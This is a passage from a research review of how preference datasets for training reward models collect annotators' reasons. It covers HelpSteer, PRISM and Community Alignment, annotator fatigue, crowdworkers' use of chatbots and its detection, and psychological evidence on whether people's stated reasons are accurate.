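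When a task has a correct answer, paying for reasons has often worked better than paying for more labels. In Zaidan and colleagues' experiment, a classifier trained on 1,600 labelled reviews was right 88.5% of the time, compared with 89.3% for one trained on 800 labelled reviews with highlights. If highlighting doubles the work, the two sets cost the same, and highlighting only half of the 800 reviews gave 89.2% for three-quarters of the cost. At the second student's speed, however, 800 highlighted reviews would cost as much as 3,600 labels, more than the researchers had. *LEAN-LIFE* tested this directly by giving the label-only model twice as many labels, and the model trained with explanations still did better. The paper argues for collecting explanations in projects that start with little or no labelled data.

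Asking for a reason can also improve the label itself. In the web-page experiment, a single worker's rating matched the expert judgment of a page's relevance 65% of the time in the standard version and 80% when workers also had to give an excerpt as their reason, even though the researchers ignored the excerpts. Combining five standard ratings raised agreement to 84–86%, while combining three ratings from the excerpt version raised it to nearly 90%. McDonnell and colleagues paid five cents per rating in both versions, so asking for excerpts was better value.

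Written arguments can improve accuracy when extra votes don't. In *MicroTalk* (Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues, 2016), workers decided whether a sentence implied that a person had lived in a place. Some explained their answers in writing, and workers who disagreed could read the opposing argument and change their minds. The researchers chose 20 especially hard sentences and simulated spending up to $1.20 on each. Labels alone reached 64% accuracy and stopped improving after three or four workers, because the majority was often wrong. The version with arguments reached 84%, though workers needed a median of 25 minutes for the 20 sentences instead of 15. Its budget also left out the cost of testing workers and setting aside those who wrote simpler explanations. Arguments did better than extra labels on a fixed budget in this study, although Kutlu and colleagues cite it as showing the opposite.

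Ready-made word lists may provide some of the benefit of reasons at almost no cost. *ER-Test* (2022) describes models trained to rely on the words that people had highlighted in short film reviews. In one setup, this raised accuracy on a separate set of long film reviews from 89.8% to 95.5%. Replacing the highlights with existing lists of positive and negative words gave 95.8%. The lists did less well on some other tests, such as checks of how a model handles names, but they required no new annotation.

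None of these comparisons shows what to buy to predict an individual. They all score answers against a shared standard, and a word list contains nobody's personal reasons. More accurate labels may not help here either, because if asking for reasons brings an annotator closer to the experts, it may hide the leaning the developer wants to record.

Nobody seems to have tested whether the same money is better spent on reasons or on extra labels when learning an individual's preferences. He and colleagues' results favour reasons if the model learns from a prompt, because accuracy levelled off after four examples, so more labels would probably have added little. Extra labels might help more if the model is trained on a person's whole record. They could also provide some of the same information as a reason. For the price of one spoken account, Ana could judge six more pairs. If several of those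 pairs set a complete answer against a correct one, her choices would show whether she values completeness or correctness more.

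## How have the largest datasets collected reasons, and what did they give up?

Four large public datasets include people's written reasons for their preference judgments. Their creators asked for short comments, which are far cheaper to collect than five-minute spoken accounts, but still had to give up something else.

| Dataset | Annotators | Reasons | What its creators gave up |
|---|---|---|---|
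| PRISM (2024) | 1,500 | Usually one per conversation | Reasons for single choices |
| HelpSteer2-Preference (2024) | 3–5 per pair of answers | 24,698, averaging 483 characters | Size and dissent |
| HelpSteer3-Preference (2025) | Over 6,400 | Up to about 121,000, averaging 215 characters | Length, dissent and identity |
| Community Alignment (2025) | 3,603 | About 103,000 | Reasons for most choices, and representativeness |

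The last two totals are estimates. HelpSteer3-Preference has up to three reasons for each of 40,476 pairs, and Community Alignment has reasons for 44% of 233,319 choices.

### PRISM: one comment for several choices

In PRISM, which Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, people talked to language models about subjects that mattered to them and chose between answers as they went. According to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, the median participant had six conversations and made 19 choices. Participants generally commented only after a conversation ended, so one comment typically covers about three choices.

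One participant complained that "it was missing asking me questions, a conversation is a back and forth". This usefully describes what that person wants from a chatbot, but it doesn't show why they picked one answer over another at any particular turn. PersonaJudge's examples paired each judgment with its own reason, but PRISM mostly lacks reasons for individual judgments.

PRISM identifies which choices came from the same person, but only one person judged each prompt. If one participant asks for kindness and another for facts, they may have different tastes, or they may have been discussing different topics, such as a bereavement and a tax form.

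### HelpSteer2: free text, then a filter

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected reasons for *HelpSteer2-Preference*, a dataset meant to train pooled reward models, by giving annotators a free-text box and almost no instructions on how to fill it. The reasons averaged about four sentences, and 98% mentioned both answers.

The researchers wanted every reason to contain a verdict in a standard form, such as "Response 1 is better", so that software could extract it. They dropped the roughly 2,000 reasons (7.6%) without one. They considered having a language model rewrite these but decided the risk of invented content was too high.

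Some of the discarded reasons described each answer's strengths and weaknesses without comparing the two. Others called the answers equal, although the researchers had left out a tie option to make annotators look harder for differences. The filter therefore removed some of the best evidence that an annotator had no preference. In the study by He and colleagues, annotators could choose neutral and often did so.

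The researchers also applied the agreement filter they later used for HelpSteer3. They kept the three closest scores for each pair of answers and dropped the pair if those scores differed by more than two points. On their scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), scores of −3, −1, 2 and 3 would fail because the closest three run from −1 to 3. Scores of −3, 1, 2 and 3 would pass, but the filter would exclude the person who gave −3.

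Agreement was 0.49 before filtering, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.84 after filtering, and to 0.88 once the researchers also removed pairs whose average score rounded to zero. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign of reliable data, but dropping the most divergent scores raises agreement even if those scores were given carefully.

An early test of the reasons was discouraging. The researchers trained one model to write a justification before its verdict and another to give only the verdict. On RewardBench, another test of reward models, the model that wrote justifications scored 88.1% and the other scored 90.0%. Training a model to imitate what annotators wrote evidently isn't enough to improve its judgment. The later gains from HelpSteer3's comments came from a different method, which rewarded a model for raising the same points as the annotators.

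### HelpSteer3: shorter reasons from many more people

For HelpSteer3-Preference, the same NVIDIA group collected more than four times as many pairs and limited each reason to 10 to 50 words. Wang and colleagues also told annotators to avoid vague statements, lists, grammatical errors and first-person phrases such as "I think that". Every reason had to open with a set sentence stating which answer was better and by how much.

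The average reason was 215 characters long, less than half the length of those in HelpSteer2-Preference, and about 40 of those characters were a fixed opening that only repeated the score. But the dataset has more reasons, so it contains up to about twice as much explanatory text in total.

Each reason covers less ground. Wang and colleagues counted how many contained common words associated with particular qualities:

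| Quality mentioned | HelpSteer2-Preference | HelpSteer3-Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 68% | 49% |
| Coherence | 67% | 50% |
| Length or detail | 47% | 31% |
| Helpfulness | 39% | 17% |
| Complexity | 17% | 9% |

They attribute the difference to the shorter text, though the two datasets also contain different prompts. The lost mentions matter for modeling an individual because an annotator who doesn't mention length may not care about it or may have run out of room.

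A minimum length doesn't guarantee a substantive reason either. In a sample record from NVIDIA's *HelpSteer 3*, one annotator preferred the first of two programs because it needed some improvements but was closer to the expected result. The comment meets the minimum length but doesn't identify anything that program does better.

The longer comments in HelpSteer3 are a poor substitute. Annotators wrote them to justify a helpfulness score for one answer, and the instructions told them not to mention the other answer. Such a comment may list an answer's faults without showing which of them decided the comparison.

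### Whose standard do the reasons express?

For HelpSteer3, NVIDIA instructed annotators to consider overall helpfulness first, then correctness, then clarity. They were normally supposed to consider length and complexity only when the answers were otherwise tied, and to lean slightly towards the shorter answer when they saw a complete tie.

These rules suit a shared standard, but they make the reasons harder to interpret as evidence about a person. An annotator who writes that an answer is more concise may like concise answers or may be applying the tie-break rule. Someone who enjoys long, detailed answers had instructions to give that preference little weight.

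The rules may also affect what people mention. When a language model sorted the HelpSteer2 reasons, only 5.9% were about qualities such as friendliness, humour or persuasiveness, and 1.4% were about whether an answer matched the user's views or writing style. Wang and colleagues conclude that their guidance kept annotators focused on substance. Annotators may instead have been swayed by tone as much as anyone else but learned to write down the approved reasons.

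### Thousands of people without identifiers

NVIDIA's sample records don't include annotator identifiers, so a lot of potential information is lost. If the work were spread evenly, each of the 6,400 annotators would have about 19 published reasons. PersonaJudge levelled off at four, so 19 would be plenty for that method. The companies that managed the annotators presumably know who did which work, because they had to pay them. Adding a random code for each person would therefore take little work beyond checking that the codes didn't compromise anyone's privacy. The most likely reason they're missing is that a pooled reward model doesn't need them.

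The annotators came from 77 countries, but in the general subset, which covers ordinary prompts and makes up nearly half of the data, 85% of annotators were in the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada. Most of the geographic variety comes from the coding and multilingual subsets, for which the researchers required software engineering experience or fluency in a particular language.

### Community Alignment: personal opinions, partly explained

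The Community Alignment researchers, most of them at Meta, told annotators to rely on their own opinions and ignore what the company or other people might value. Annotators in five countries chose between four answers at each turn of a conversation. They began with prompts from the researchers and then wrote their own. The median annotator completed 26 conversations containing 67 choices.

The reasons annotators can give depend on the answers they see. If a user mentions struggling with a loss and all four answers are secular, an annotator who wants a religious one has no way to show it. The researchers therefore had a model write several answers at once that reflected diverse values. In a test on everyday prompts, this raised the share of four-answer sets with at least one answer reflecting traditional values, such as religion and family ties, from 15% to 60%. The drawback is that all the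 answers came from one model, Llama 3.3 70B, whereas HelpSteer3 used 17, so some of the reasons may be reactions to that model's tendencies.

During training, annotators completed ten conversations and had to explain their choice at every turn. In the main phase, they explained only 28% of their choices. The overall figure of 44% presumably includes the training explanations. If so, roughly 22% of the published choices and about half of the explanations come from training, when annotators were still learning the task.

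The researchers introduced the 28% requirement to check quality. A sample of explanations is enough to catch careless work, but it leaves most choices unexplained. Checking quality also doesn't determine which choices would be most informative to explain.

Even partial coverage gives a substantial record for each person. If explanations were spread evenly, the median annotator would have about 29, compared with about six comments on whole conversations in PRISM. The dataset also includes 2,582 sets of prompts and answers that at least ten people judged, so a model can learn from differences between people who read the same answers.

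HelpSteer2-Preference collected choices and explanations from three to five annotators per pair a year before Community Alignment, which *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* describes as the first preference dataset in which several annotators judged the same prompts and explained their choices. Community Alignment goes further by combining larger groups with a record of who made each choice. The paper also called it the largest open-source multilingual preference dataset as of February 2026.

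### How auditors checked the explanations

Annotators had to pass two kinds of check during training. About 9% of the tasks were attention tests, in which only one answer was relevant to the prompt. If the prompt asked for a school science essay, for example, the other answers might be a recipe, a joke and advice on booking a cruise. The researchers removed anyone who failed two or more.

The second check was an audit in which trained staff from the research team and the annotation company read a random sample of more than 1,000 conversations and rated each explanation as high, medium or low quality. The researchers organised annotators into groups of 500 who shared a country and language. A group could move on to the main phase only when at least 85% of its audited explanations were rated medium or high and it had passed at least 85% of its attention tests.

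The quality bar applied to groups, so a person who wrote poor explanations could pass if the rest of the group did well. The sample was also small. With ten training conversations each, 3,603 annotators would have produced about 36,000 conversations, so an audit of 1,000 would cover about 3% of them.

A similar audit continued in the main phase. The researchers removed annotators who gave low-quality explanations two or more times, copied and pasted text, or seemed to be using AI tools. They removed more than 350 people for failing multiple checks, equal to about a tenth of the number in the dataset. If the main-phase audit was about as small as the first, most annotators never had a conversation audited. A rule requiring two bad explanations would then have missed many people unless staff were already watching them.

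Rating explanations for quality is also different from checking whether they are true. For example, one of NVIDIA's sample comments on a computer program is more than 80 words long and makes specific criticisms, including that the program fails to reverse the order of the words, reverse the letters in each word or enforce a limit of 20 words. The published code does all three. An auditor who looked only for detail would probably pass this comment. Checking it against the code would take programming skills and far more time.

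Community Alignment's audits can show that annotators made an effort and wrote something specific, but not that their explanations are faithful, and the paper doesn't claim otherwise. An auditor could confirm every statement an annotator made about an answer and still be unable to confirm that those points decided the annotator's choice.

Audits also change who remains in a dataset. An annotator with consistent preferences but weak writing skills may look careless, and removing such people leaves annotators who are better than the public at explaining their preferences.

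### Why writing in English narrows the pool

Annotators may have had particular trouble expressing themselves in Community Alignment because they all had to write their explanations in English. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in other languages, so an annotator might read four answers in Hindi or Portuguese, choose one, and then explain the choice in a second language. The researchers required English so that the same management teams could audit every region.

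The instructions were in English too, and the annotation company screened people for some English proficiency. The researchers acknowledge that the results may not represent regions or populations that don't speak English. They also suspect that the English requirement made it harder to recruit people with less education.

The education figures suggest that language was only part of the problem. The share of annotators with no more than a secondary education was 17% in Brazil, 16% in Italy, 15% in India, 8% in the United States and 7% in France. The United States had the second-lowest share even though English is its main language. The researchers point out that people who do this kind of online work tend to be more educated than average, which would affect every country.

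Writing in a second language may also make explanations shorter or simpler, though nobody seems to have tested this directly on preference judgments. In HelpSteer3, reasons in the multilingual subset averaged 144 characters, compared with 228 in the general subset. But a different company managed the multilingual annotators, and the multilingual prompts may have been easier, so language is only one possible cause.

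Annotators could instead write in their own language, and auditors could read a machine translation. This would widen the pool at little cost. Translation might smooth over some of an annotator's wording, but only after the annotator had finished explaining, and the original text would still be available.

### Why older annotators needed help

Annotators over 55 had so much difficulty with the Community Alignment software that staff had to help them over live video calls, and their work was still often late or incomplete. The software's design may explain much of this, since the instructions included a warning that the page had two scrollbars. Recording replays or spoken accounts would give these annotators more steps to struggle with, unless the designers simplified the whole process.

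People aged 55 and over made up 12% of the annotators in the United States, 9% in Italy, 8% in Brazil and France, and 4% in India. In India, 74% of the annotators were under 35, and 69% were men. The researchers intended some skew towards younger people because they were trying to match each country's generative AI users rather than its whole adult population, but the final pool still missed their targets by a wide margin.

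After the first round of collection in April and May 2025, the researchers ran a second in September and October that concentrated on underrepresented groups. They also selected a subset from each country that was balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. Most groups' shares were within five percentage points of their targets, but for people over 55 in France and Italy, the researchers had to allow a gap of up to ten points.

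They had also planned to balance education but found it too difficult, and they warn against treating the subsets as fully representative. Balancing also reduces the amount of data, as the subsets contain only 2,215 of the 3,603 annotators. Personalisation research needs a longer record from each person, so the researchers made a second version limited to people with at least ten conversations, leaving 1,850.

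## What do fatigue and haste do to the reasons people write?

A long record from each annotator requires that person to explain many choices, and the later explanations may be less careful than the first. Burden is the time and mental effort each explanation takes, so it is present from the first item. Fatigue is the decline in effort or accuracy as an annotator keeps working. Satisficing, a term from survey research, means giving an answer that is merely good enough. People satisfice when they are tired, and also when they are fresh but see no benefit in doing better.

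All of these leave traces in a set of rationales, though most traces also have an innocent explanation.

| What appears in the data | Likely problem | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Short reasons from the first item onwards | Burden or satisficing | The person writes concisely |
| Reasons that get shorter as work goes on | Fatigue | The person has learned to explain quickly |
| Stock phrases that would fit any item | Satisficing | The person applies the same criterion every time |
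| Skipped explanations | Burden or fatigue | The person had no clear preference |
| Leaving before the end | Burden or fatigue | The person had other commitments |

Stock phrases are a particular problem when modelling individual annotators. If Ana writes "ready to use" 30 times, completeness may be her real criterion, or she may have found a phrase that satisfies the auditors. Researchers can partly check this against her labels, because if she does judge by completeness, she should usually pick the more complete answer.

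Sincere answers to open questions are uneven. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) compared real answers to three surveys from before 2020 with answers from AI agents that imitated the same respondents. In a survey about mental health in the technology industry, people typically answered two of the open questions, while the agents answered ten. In a survey of PhD students, the shortest answer was typically two words for a person and six for an agent, and people's answers varied in length about twice as much as the agents' did. The comparison doesn't show how much of this unevenness came from fatigue, since a two-word answer may be all that somebody has to say.

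Dropout can be high even in a short survey. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed researchers about their experience of collecting free text online. Of the 401 people who opened the survey, 162 finished it, and the median time was about 14 minutes. Many of the others may have opened it only to look, and paid annotators have more reason to stay. But 14 minutes of speech would cover only about three of the judgments in PersonaJudge.

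### Three annotators over seven batches

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) tracks a decline in agreement between annotators. Three students labelled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate, and the software recorded the time of every label. Chance-corrected agreement fell from 0.92 in the first of the seven main batches to 0.60 in the last. Two annotators gave the same label to about 94% of tweets at first and about 70% at the end.

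Meanwhile, the average run of identical labels rose from 1.4–1.5 labels during training to 1.7–1.9 in the last two batches, and the trend was clear for two of the three students. Those two also produced more streaks of five or more identical labels in the batches where agreement fell most. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret this as a sign of working on autopilot. The change is small, however. If the final labels came in random order, the average run would be about 1.6, so the students went from repeating labels slightly less often than chance to slightly more often. A change in the mix of tweets could have a similar effect.

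Speed was a poor warning sign of disagreement. The median time between labels fell from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 seconds by the sixth batch, but the biggest speed-up in the main batches came early, while agreement was still high. Annotators also spent about as long on tweets they disagreed about as on tweets they all agreed on.

The best predictor of agreement was how close in time the three students labelled a tweet. Agreement was 0.98 when all three labelled it within a minute of each other and 0.65 when the labels were more than a day apart. The researchers suggest that people who work at the same time have similar energy levels and interpret borderline cases similarly. The students may also have sat together and talked. All three labelled the same tweet within a minute of each other 901 times, which would be surprising unless they had started together and kept pace.

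The gaps between annotators also grew over the project, but the later batches coincided with tests and assignment deadlines, so the study can't separate fatigue from pressure outside the job. The students also did not use the software's comment field, so the study measures only their labels and not their reasons. Reasons take more effort than labels, so they might deteriorate sooner, but that is an extrapolation.

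### When an annotator's state changes the preference

Tiredness or distress might change what people prefer as well as how carefully they work. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, calculate the effect this would have. If a share f of the labels comes from people whose state raises their probability of preferring a certain kind of answer by δ, the overall probability rises by f × δ. With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, a 50% preference becomes 53%, and a reward model that fits the labels exactly gives that kind of answer about 0.12 more reward.

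Recruiting more people under the same conditions doesn't remove this shift, and it may not add much information if colleagues' judgments are correlated. For groups of n people whose judgments have a correlation of ρ, the equivalent number of independent annotators is the total number divided by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 annotators are equivalent to only about 48 independent ones.

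The paper shows that averaging would not remove a shift shared across annotators, but it doesn't show that any such shift has occurred. Its numbers are illustrative, and it contains no new data from annotators. The evidence of psychological strain comes mostly from content moderation, where people look at violent and abusive material all day. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that direct evidence from preference ranking is limited, and that the available datasets usually leave out breaks, workload and time on task.

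The same arithmetic applies to a single person's record. If Ben prefers shorter answers when he is tired, a model trained on his whole record will learn a blend of his rested and tired preferences. Timestamped reasons might reveal the change, provided he still explains himself properly when tired.

PersonaJudge's annotators spent more than nine hours on each set of 100 items, so the study could have been a good place to look for such effects. But He and colleagues list among its limitations that they did not use a workload questionnaire such as the NASA-TLX, which measures mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration. The experiment also can't show whether breaks helped, because all annotators were free to take them.

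### Why writing tasks invite chatbots

An annotator who is tired or in a hurry can also have a chatbot write the reason. In June 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid Mechanical Turk workers $1 to summarise a medical abstract in about 100 words (*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). They trained a detector on older human summaries and on ChatGPT's summaries of the same abstracts, and estimated that workers had used a chatbot for 33% to 46% of the new summaries. The estimate comes from only 46 summaries.

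The researchers expected a summary to take about four minutes, which would make the pay $15 an hour. A worker who used a chatbot and finished in one minute would earn $60 an hour. Workers gain less from using a chatbot on a task that needs only a click, because they still have to copy the question into it and save only the time it takes to think. On a writing task, the same copying also saves the time it takes to write, and workers can use the task's instructions as the prompt. Many of the workers in the study had copied the instructions.

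Annotators can also use a chatbot to choose between the answers, since most of the work in a preference judgment is reading and comparing them. Asking for reasons might even make the labels worse, because an annotator who pastes both answers into a chatbot to get an explanation will probably also see which answer it picks, and may choose the same one.

Haste is only one motive for using language models to help answer open questions. Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025), in *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, asked participants on Prolific, a platform that recruits people for research, whether they did this, and 34% said yes. Zulkey (2024), in *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate*, reports that the study had about 800 participants and that 40% of them had already taken seven or more surveys in the previous 24 hours. Participants most often said they used AI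 because they needed help expressing their thoughts, and many also said they used it when instructions were unclear.

An annotator's motive for using a chatbot affects whether the reason she submits is her own. A chatbot asked to tidy up her grammar may leave her reason intact, but one asked why the first answer is better will invent a reason for her. That inferred rationale, submitted under her name, could easily pass an audit.

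Chatbots also make different people sound alike. Zhang, Xu and Alvero compared human answers from before ChatGPT with answers they had generated, and found the generated ones more uniform and more positive. *An Investigation on How AI-Generated Responses Affect Software Engineering Surveys* (2025) describes two participants in a survey of technology students who told the same story about a cybersecurity workshop at school and a relative who had fallen for an online scam. A model trained on such answers would learn the chatbot's habits as if several different people shared them.

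### Assisted answers and automated ones

Recent estimates of AI use in survey answers range from under 1% to about a third, largely because they count different things. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) distinguish people who use a chatbot to help with some answers from AI agents that complete whole surveys. The 34% figure is the share of people who have ever used a chatbot for help, not the share of answers affected. Similarly, Velutharambath and colleagues found that 44 of 100 researchers who had collected free text had noticed chatbot-written answers, but that count would include a researcher who noticed only one suspicious answer in a thousand.

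Survey responses can be fully automated. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an agent that gave coherent, plausible answers and evaded standard checks. Whether such automation is common is disputed. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies as probably non-human, but about 16% of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk. The flagged responses were so poor that the researchers attributed them to old-fashioned scripted bots.

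Prolific funded that study and built the detector, and Westwood objects that outside researchers can't check it. The participants also had high approval ratings, so the result may not hold for a less selective pool. Still, a developer who hires known annotators and asks each of them for hundreds of reasons is probably more likely to have trouble with annotators using AI to help write their reasons than with bots posing as annotators.

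### What reduces chatbot use

In July 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues tested some ways to prevent chatbot use by randomly assigning 720 people on Prolific to nine versions of the summarising task (*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, 2023). Some versions asked people to use their own words (an indirect request) or told them not to use chatbots (a direct one). Some also showed the abstract as an image or disabled copying and pasting. The table gives the estimated share of chatbot-written summaries.

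| | No hurdle | Abstract as an image | No copying and pasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Indirect request | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct request | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

Directly asking people not to use chatbots, combined with either hurdle, cut chatbot use by almost half. The indirect request had no clear effect by itself. Asking people afterwards whether they had used a chatbot was unreliable, because only 11 of the 31 people with the most obvious signs of chatbot use admitted it.

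Among summaries that the detector classed as human, those written after the direct request kept about six percentage points fewer of the essential keywords. The request may have led honest workers to put in less effort. Alternatively, the detector may have missed some chatbot-written summaries in the other groups, which would have raised those groups' keyword share because chatbot summaries kept more keywords.

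A later case has more dramatic numbers but is weaker evidence. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot in which 45% of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open question. In the main study, the researchers blocked pasting and added other checks, and 4.7% tried to copy or paste. Participants were not randomly assigned to the two versions, and copying a question isn't proof of cheating. A few participants who passed every check submitted identical nonsensical answers.

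Hurdles have probably become less effective since 2023. Rilla and colleagues point out that models can now read screenshots and agents can operate a browser. Hurdles also remove evidence, since researchers who disable pasting can no longer use pasted text to identify people who used a chatbot.

### What detectors miss

AI-written survey responses are easiest to detect when the respondent has put in the least effort. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie measured detection with AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a random AI-written response as more likely to be AI-written than a random human one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. When a model wrote an answer from the question alone, the best existing detectors reached 0.79 to 0.93, depending on the survey. When agents imitated a particular person throughout a survey, the best result in each test averaged only 0.61.

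The researchers raised this to 0.75 by looking at all of a respondent's answers together. Their method compares each new respondent with five known to be human and measures differences typical of AI, such as a longer minimum answer length, more even answer lengths, wording closer to the question's and fewer skipped questions. The respondent's score is the largest of these differences.

The method is still too weak to justify dismissing anybody. At a setting that wrongly flags 5% of human respondents, it catches 28% of the agents. Suppose agents did the work of 100 out of 1,000 annotators. The method would catch about 28 of them and wrongly flag 45 of the 900 honest people, so most of those it flagged would be innocent.

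It would probably do worse on annotation than on surveys, because annotation rules suppress the differences it relies on. HelpSteer3's ten-word minimum prevented two-word reasons, and requiring annotators to explain every choice prevents them from skipping explanations. Such rules appear to reduce satisficing, but they also make honest annotators look more like machines.

Text detectors can't help with labels. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that needs only labels. The developer first has a chatbot label the items, then groups the items by the label it gave them. Within each group, the method scores an annotator by how much more often they agree with a colleague about the same item than about two different items. Someone who copies the chatbot gives every item in the group the same label, so their score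 is near zero.

The method worked well when the researchers added simulated cheats to data from real annotators. Its drawback for modelling individuals is that an honest annotator whose tastes have nothing in common with their colleagues' would also score near zero.

### Pay and breaks

When a fee is fixed per item, every minute saved raises a worker's hourly earnings, which rewards writing short reasons and using chatbots. Hourly pay weakens that incentive but evidently doesn't guarantee care. The Setswana annotators received their university's hourly rate, and their agreement still fell. Participants in the 2023 prevention experiment received £10 an hour, and more than a quarter of their summaries appeared to be chatbot-written when nothing discouraged chatbot use. Neither study compared hourly pay with pay per item on the same task, so we can't tell from them which produces better reasons.

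The evidence on breaks is just as indirect. Pauses presumably helped PersonaJudge's annotators get through the work, but agreement among the Setswana students was lowest in their later batches, which they spread over more sessions with longer rests. Coursework may explain both the longer rests and the lower agreement, or people's standards may drift between sessions. Mortágua (2025), in *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning*, tested a system that assigns items to people according to their mood and tiredness. The system reduced errors, but the annotators were simulations programmed to become less accurate as they tired, so the result can't show how much real people would benefit.

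### Who is left at the end

Dropout, like auditing, favours people who find explaining easy. It may also remove particular preferences from the data. People who judge by overall impression may find it harder to give reasons than people who work through a checklist, and if they drop out, the remaining responses will make human judgment look more methodical than it is.

Efforts to remove chatbot users can skew the pool further. According to Zulkey, participants were more likely to report using AI if they were new to Prolific, male, Black, Republican or college-educated. Even a perfect detector would therefore remove some groups more than others. Annotators who write in a second language also risk being removed, because a reason they translated with a chatbot may look much like one the chatbot generated.

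Of the 44 researchers in Velutharambath and colleagues' survey who had noticed chatbot-written answers, 17 rejected submissions, 17 blocked workers and seven withheld payment. They relied most on two signs, an AI-like writing style and unusually fast work, but neither proves that a worker used a chatbot.

A developer can estimate part of the skew by comparing the labels people gave before dropping out with the labels of those who stayed. For example, if the people who left favored longer answers or disagreed with the majority more often, the finished dataset underrepresents those choices. The comparison misses anyone who looked at the task and never started.

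## Are the reasons people give the ones they judged by?

A rested, honest annotator who writes every word herself can still be wrong about why she preferred an answer. How much this matters depends on what a developer means by a faithful reason, which could be one that caused the judgment, one the annotator endorses on reflection, or one that predicts her later judgments.

A reason can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose Ana prefers the complete program to the single line. The table lists three possible causes of her preference and the reason she would give in each case.

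| What moved Ana | Her stated reason | Did it cause the choice? | Would she endorse it later? | Does it predict other choices? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The program was on the right of the screen | It was ready to use | No | Yes | No |
| The program was longer | It was ready to use | No | Yes | Usually |
| She wrongly thought the line would crash | The line would crash | Yes | No | Usually |

Reasons used to model Ana's future choices mostly need to predict them, but a reason that predicts her choices without causing them can stop working. If Ana says she chooses answers that are "ready to use" but is actually swayed by length, her stated reason would still predict her choices well, because longer answers are usually more complete. It would fail when somebody padded an incomplete answer, since Ana would choose that answer and the model would predict that she wouldn't. Whether people endorse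 a reason matters more to developers who want a model to follow what people would stand by, even if something else swayed them at the time.

### When people misreport what moved them

The classic evidence against trusting people's reasons comes from Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one study, 52 shoppers examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked about it, nearly everybody denied that it had mattered.

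In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then answered questions such as naming a detergent. Learning "ocean–moon" made them more likely to say Tide. Across eight such cues, the share giving the expected answer rose from 10% to 20%. Most students could still recall the word pairs but gave other reasons for their answers, such as that their mothers used Tide. Their mothers may well have used it, and that may have mattered more than the cue did.

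Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explaining a decision often pick a plausible cause, much as an onlooker would, without consulting any memory of how they decided. To test this, the researchers had participants make four judgments about a person and report how much various facts had influenced each one. Outsiders guessed at the influence of those facts from brief descriptions alone. The participants' average reports correlated strongly with the outsiders' average guesses (0.77 to 0.99). Participants were accurate about what had shaped their judgment of intelligence (0.94), but so were the outsiders (0.98). On the other three judgments, the participants' reports bore almost no relation to the actual effects.

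These are group averages, so they can't show whether Ana knows more about her own reasons than a stranger would, which is what matters for modelling individuals. Nisbett and Wilson also concede that they picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, and that shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish.

The same theory predicts that people will report their reasons accurately when the real cause was noticeable and plausible, and when few other plausible causes were available. Clinical psychologists and stockbrokers, for example, have some idea of how they weigh evidence, which Nisbett and Wilson attribute to having learned explicit rules. An annotator who rejects a program because it crashed will therefore probably say so. She is less likely to notice the effect of an answer's position on the screen, of the item she judged just before, or of something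 an answer left out. Her reports should also become less accurate over time, as she forgets the details and relies on stock explanations.

### Reporting thoughts and explaining them

In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) replied that most of these failures came from asking the wrong questions. In their model, people can report what they paid attention to if it is still in short-term memory or they can retrieve it. They have to infer anything they never paid attention to. In one study that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed, researchers asked participants why they had taken more electric shock than average. The participants couldn't have remembered the answer, because they had never compared themselves with the average. In other studies, researchers asked too late or asked for a general summary of many decisions.

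They advise asking people, immediately after a particular decision, what they remember thinking. They cite a card-sorting experiment in which people stated a rule before placing each card and then contradicted it on only 11 of 34,408 trials. In another, people explained each placement afterwards, and the explanation fitted on all but two of 1,962 trials. The first result is stronger evidence, because a person explaining a choice after making it will naturally give a reason that fits. Both tasks had simple rules, unlike a comparison of two long answers.

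*How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life* (Ericsson and Simon, 1998) distinguishes explaining from thinking aloud. Someone thinking aloud during mental arithmetic produces fragments such as "carry the 2". Someone explaining has to turn those thoughts into sentences a listener can follow, correct any confusion and add links that were never part of the original thinking. Across more than 30 studies, Ericsson and Simon found that thinking aloud, with proper instructions, did not systematically change the course of people's thoughts. Describing and explaining their thoughts often changed how people performed, mostly for the better.

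By this standard, nearly all the rationales in preference datasets are explanations. HelpSteer3's annotators, for example, were justifying a choice to a reader. PersonaJudge follows the advice more closely, because its replays remind annotators of one specific decision, but the researchers still asked why. Annotators can also infer a reason from the replay. One who sees herself scrolling back may conclude that she was checking a fact, whether or not she was.

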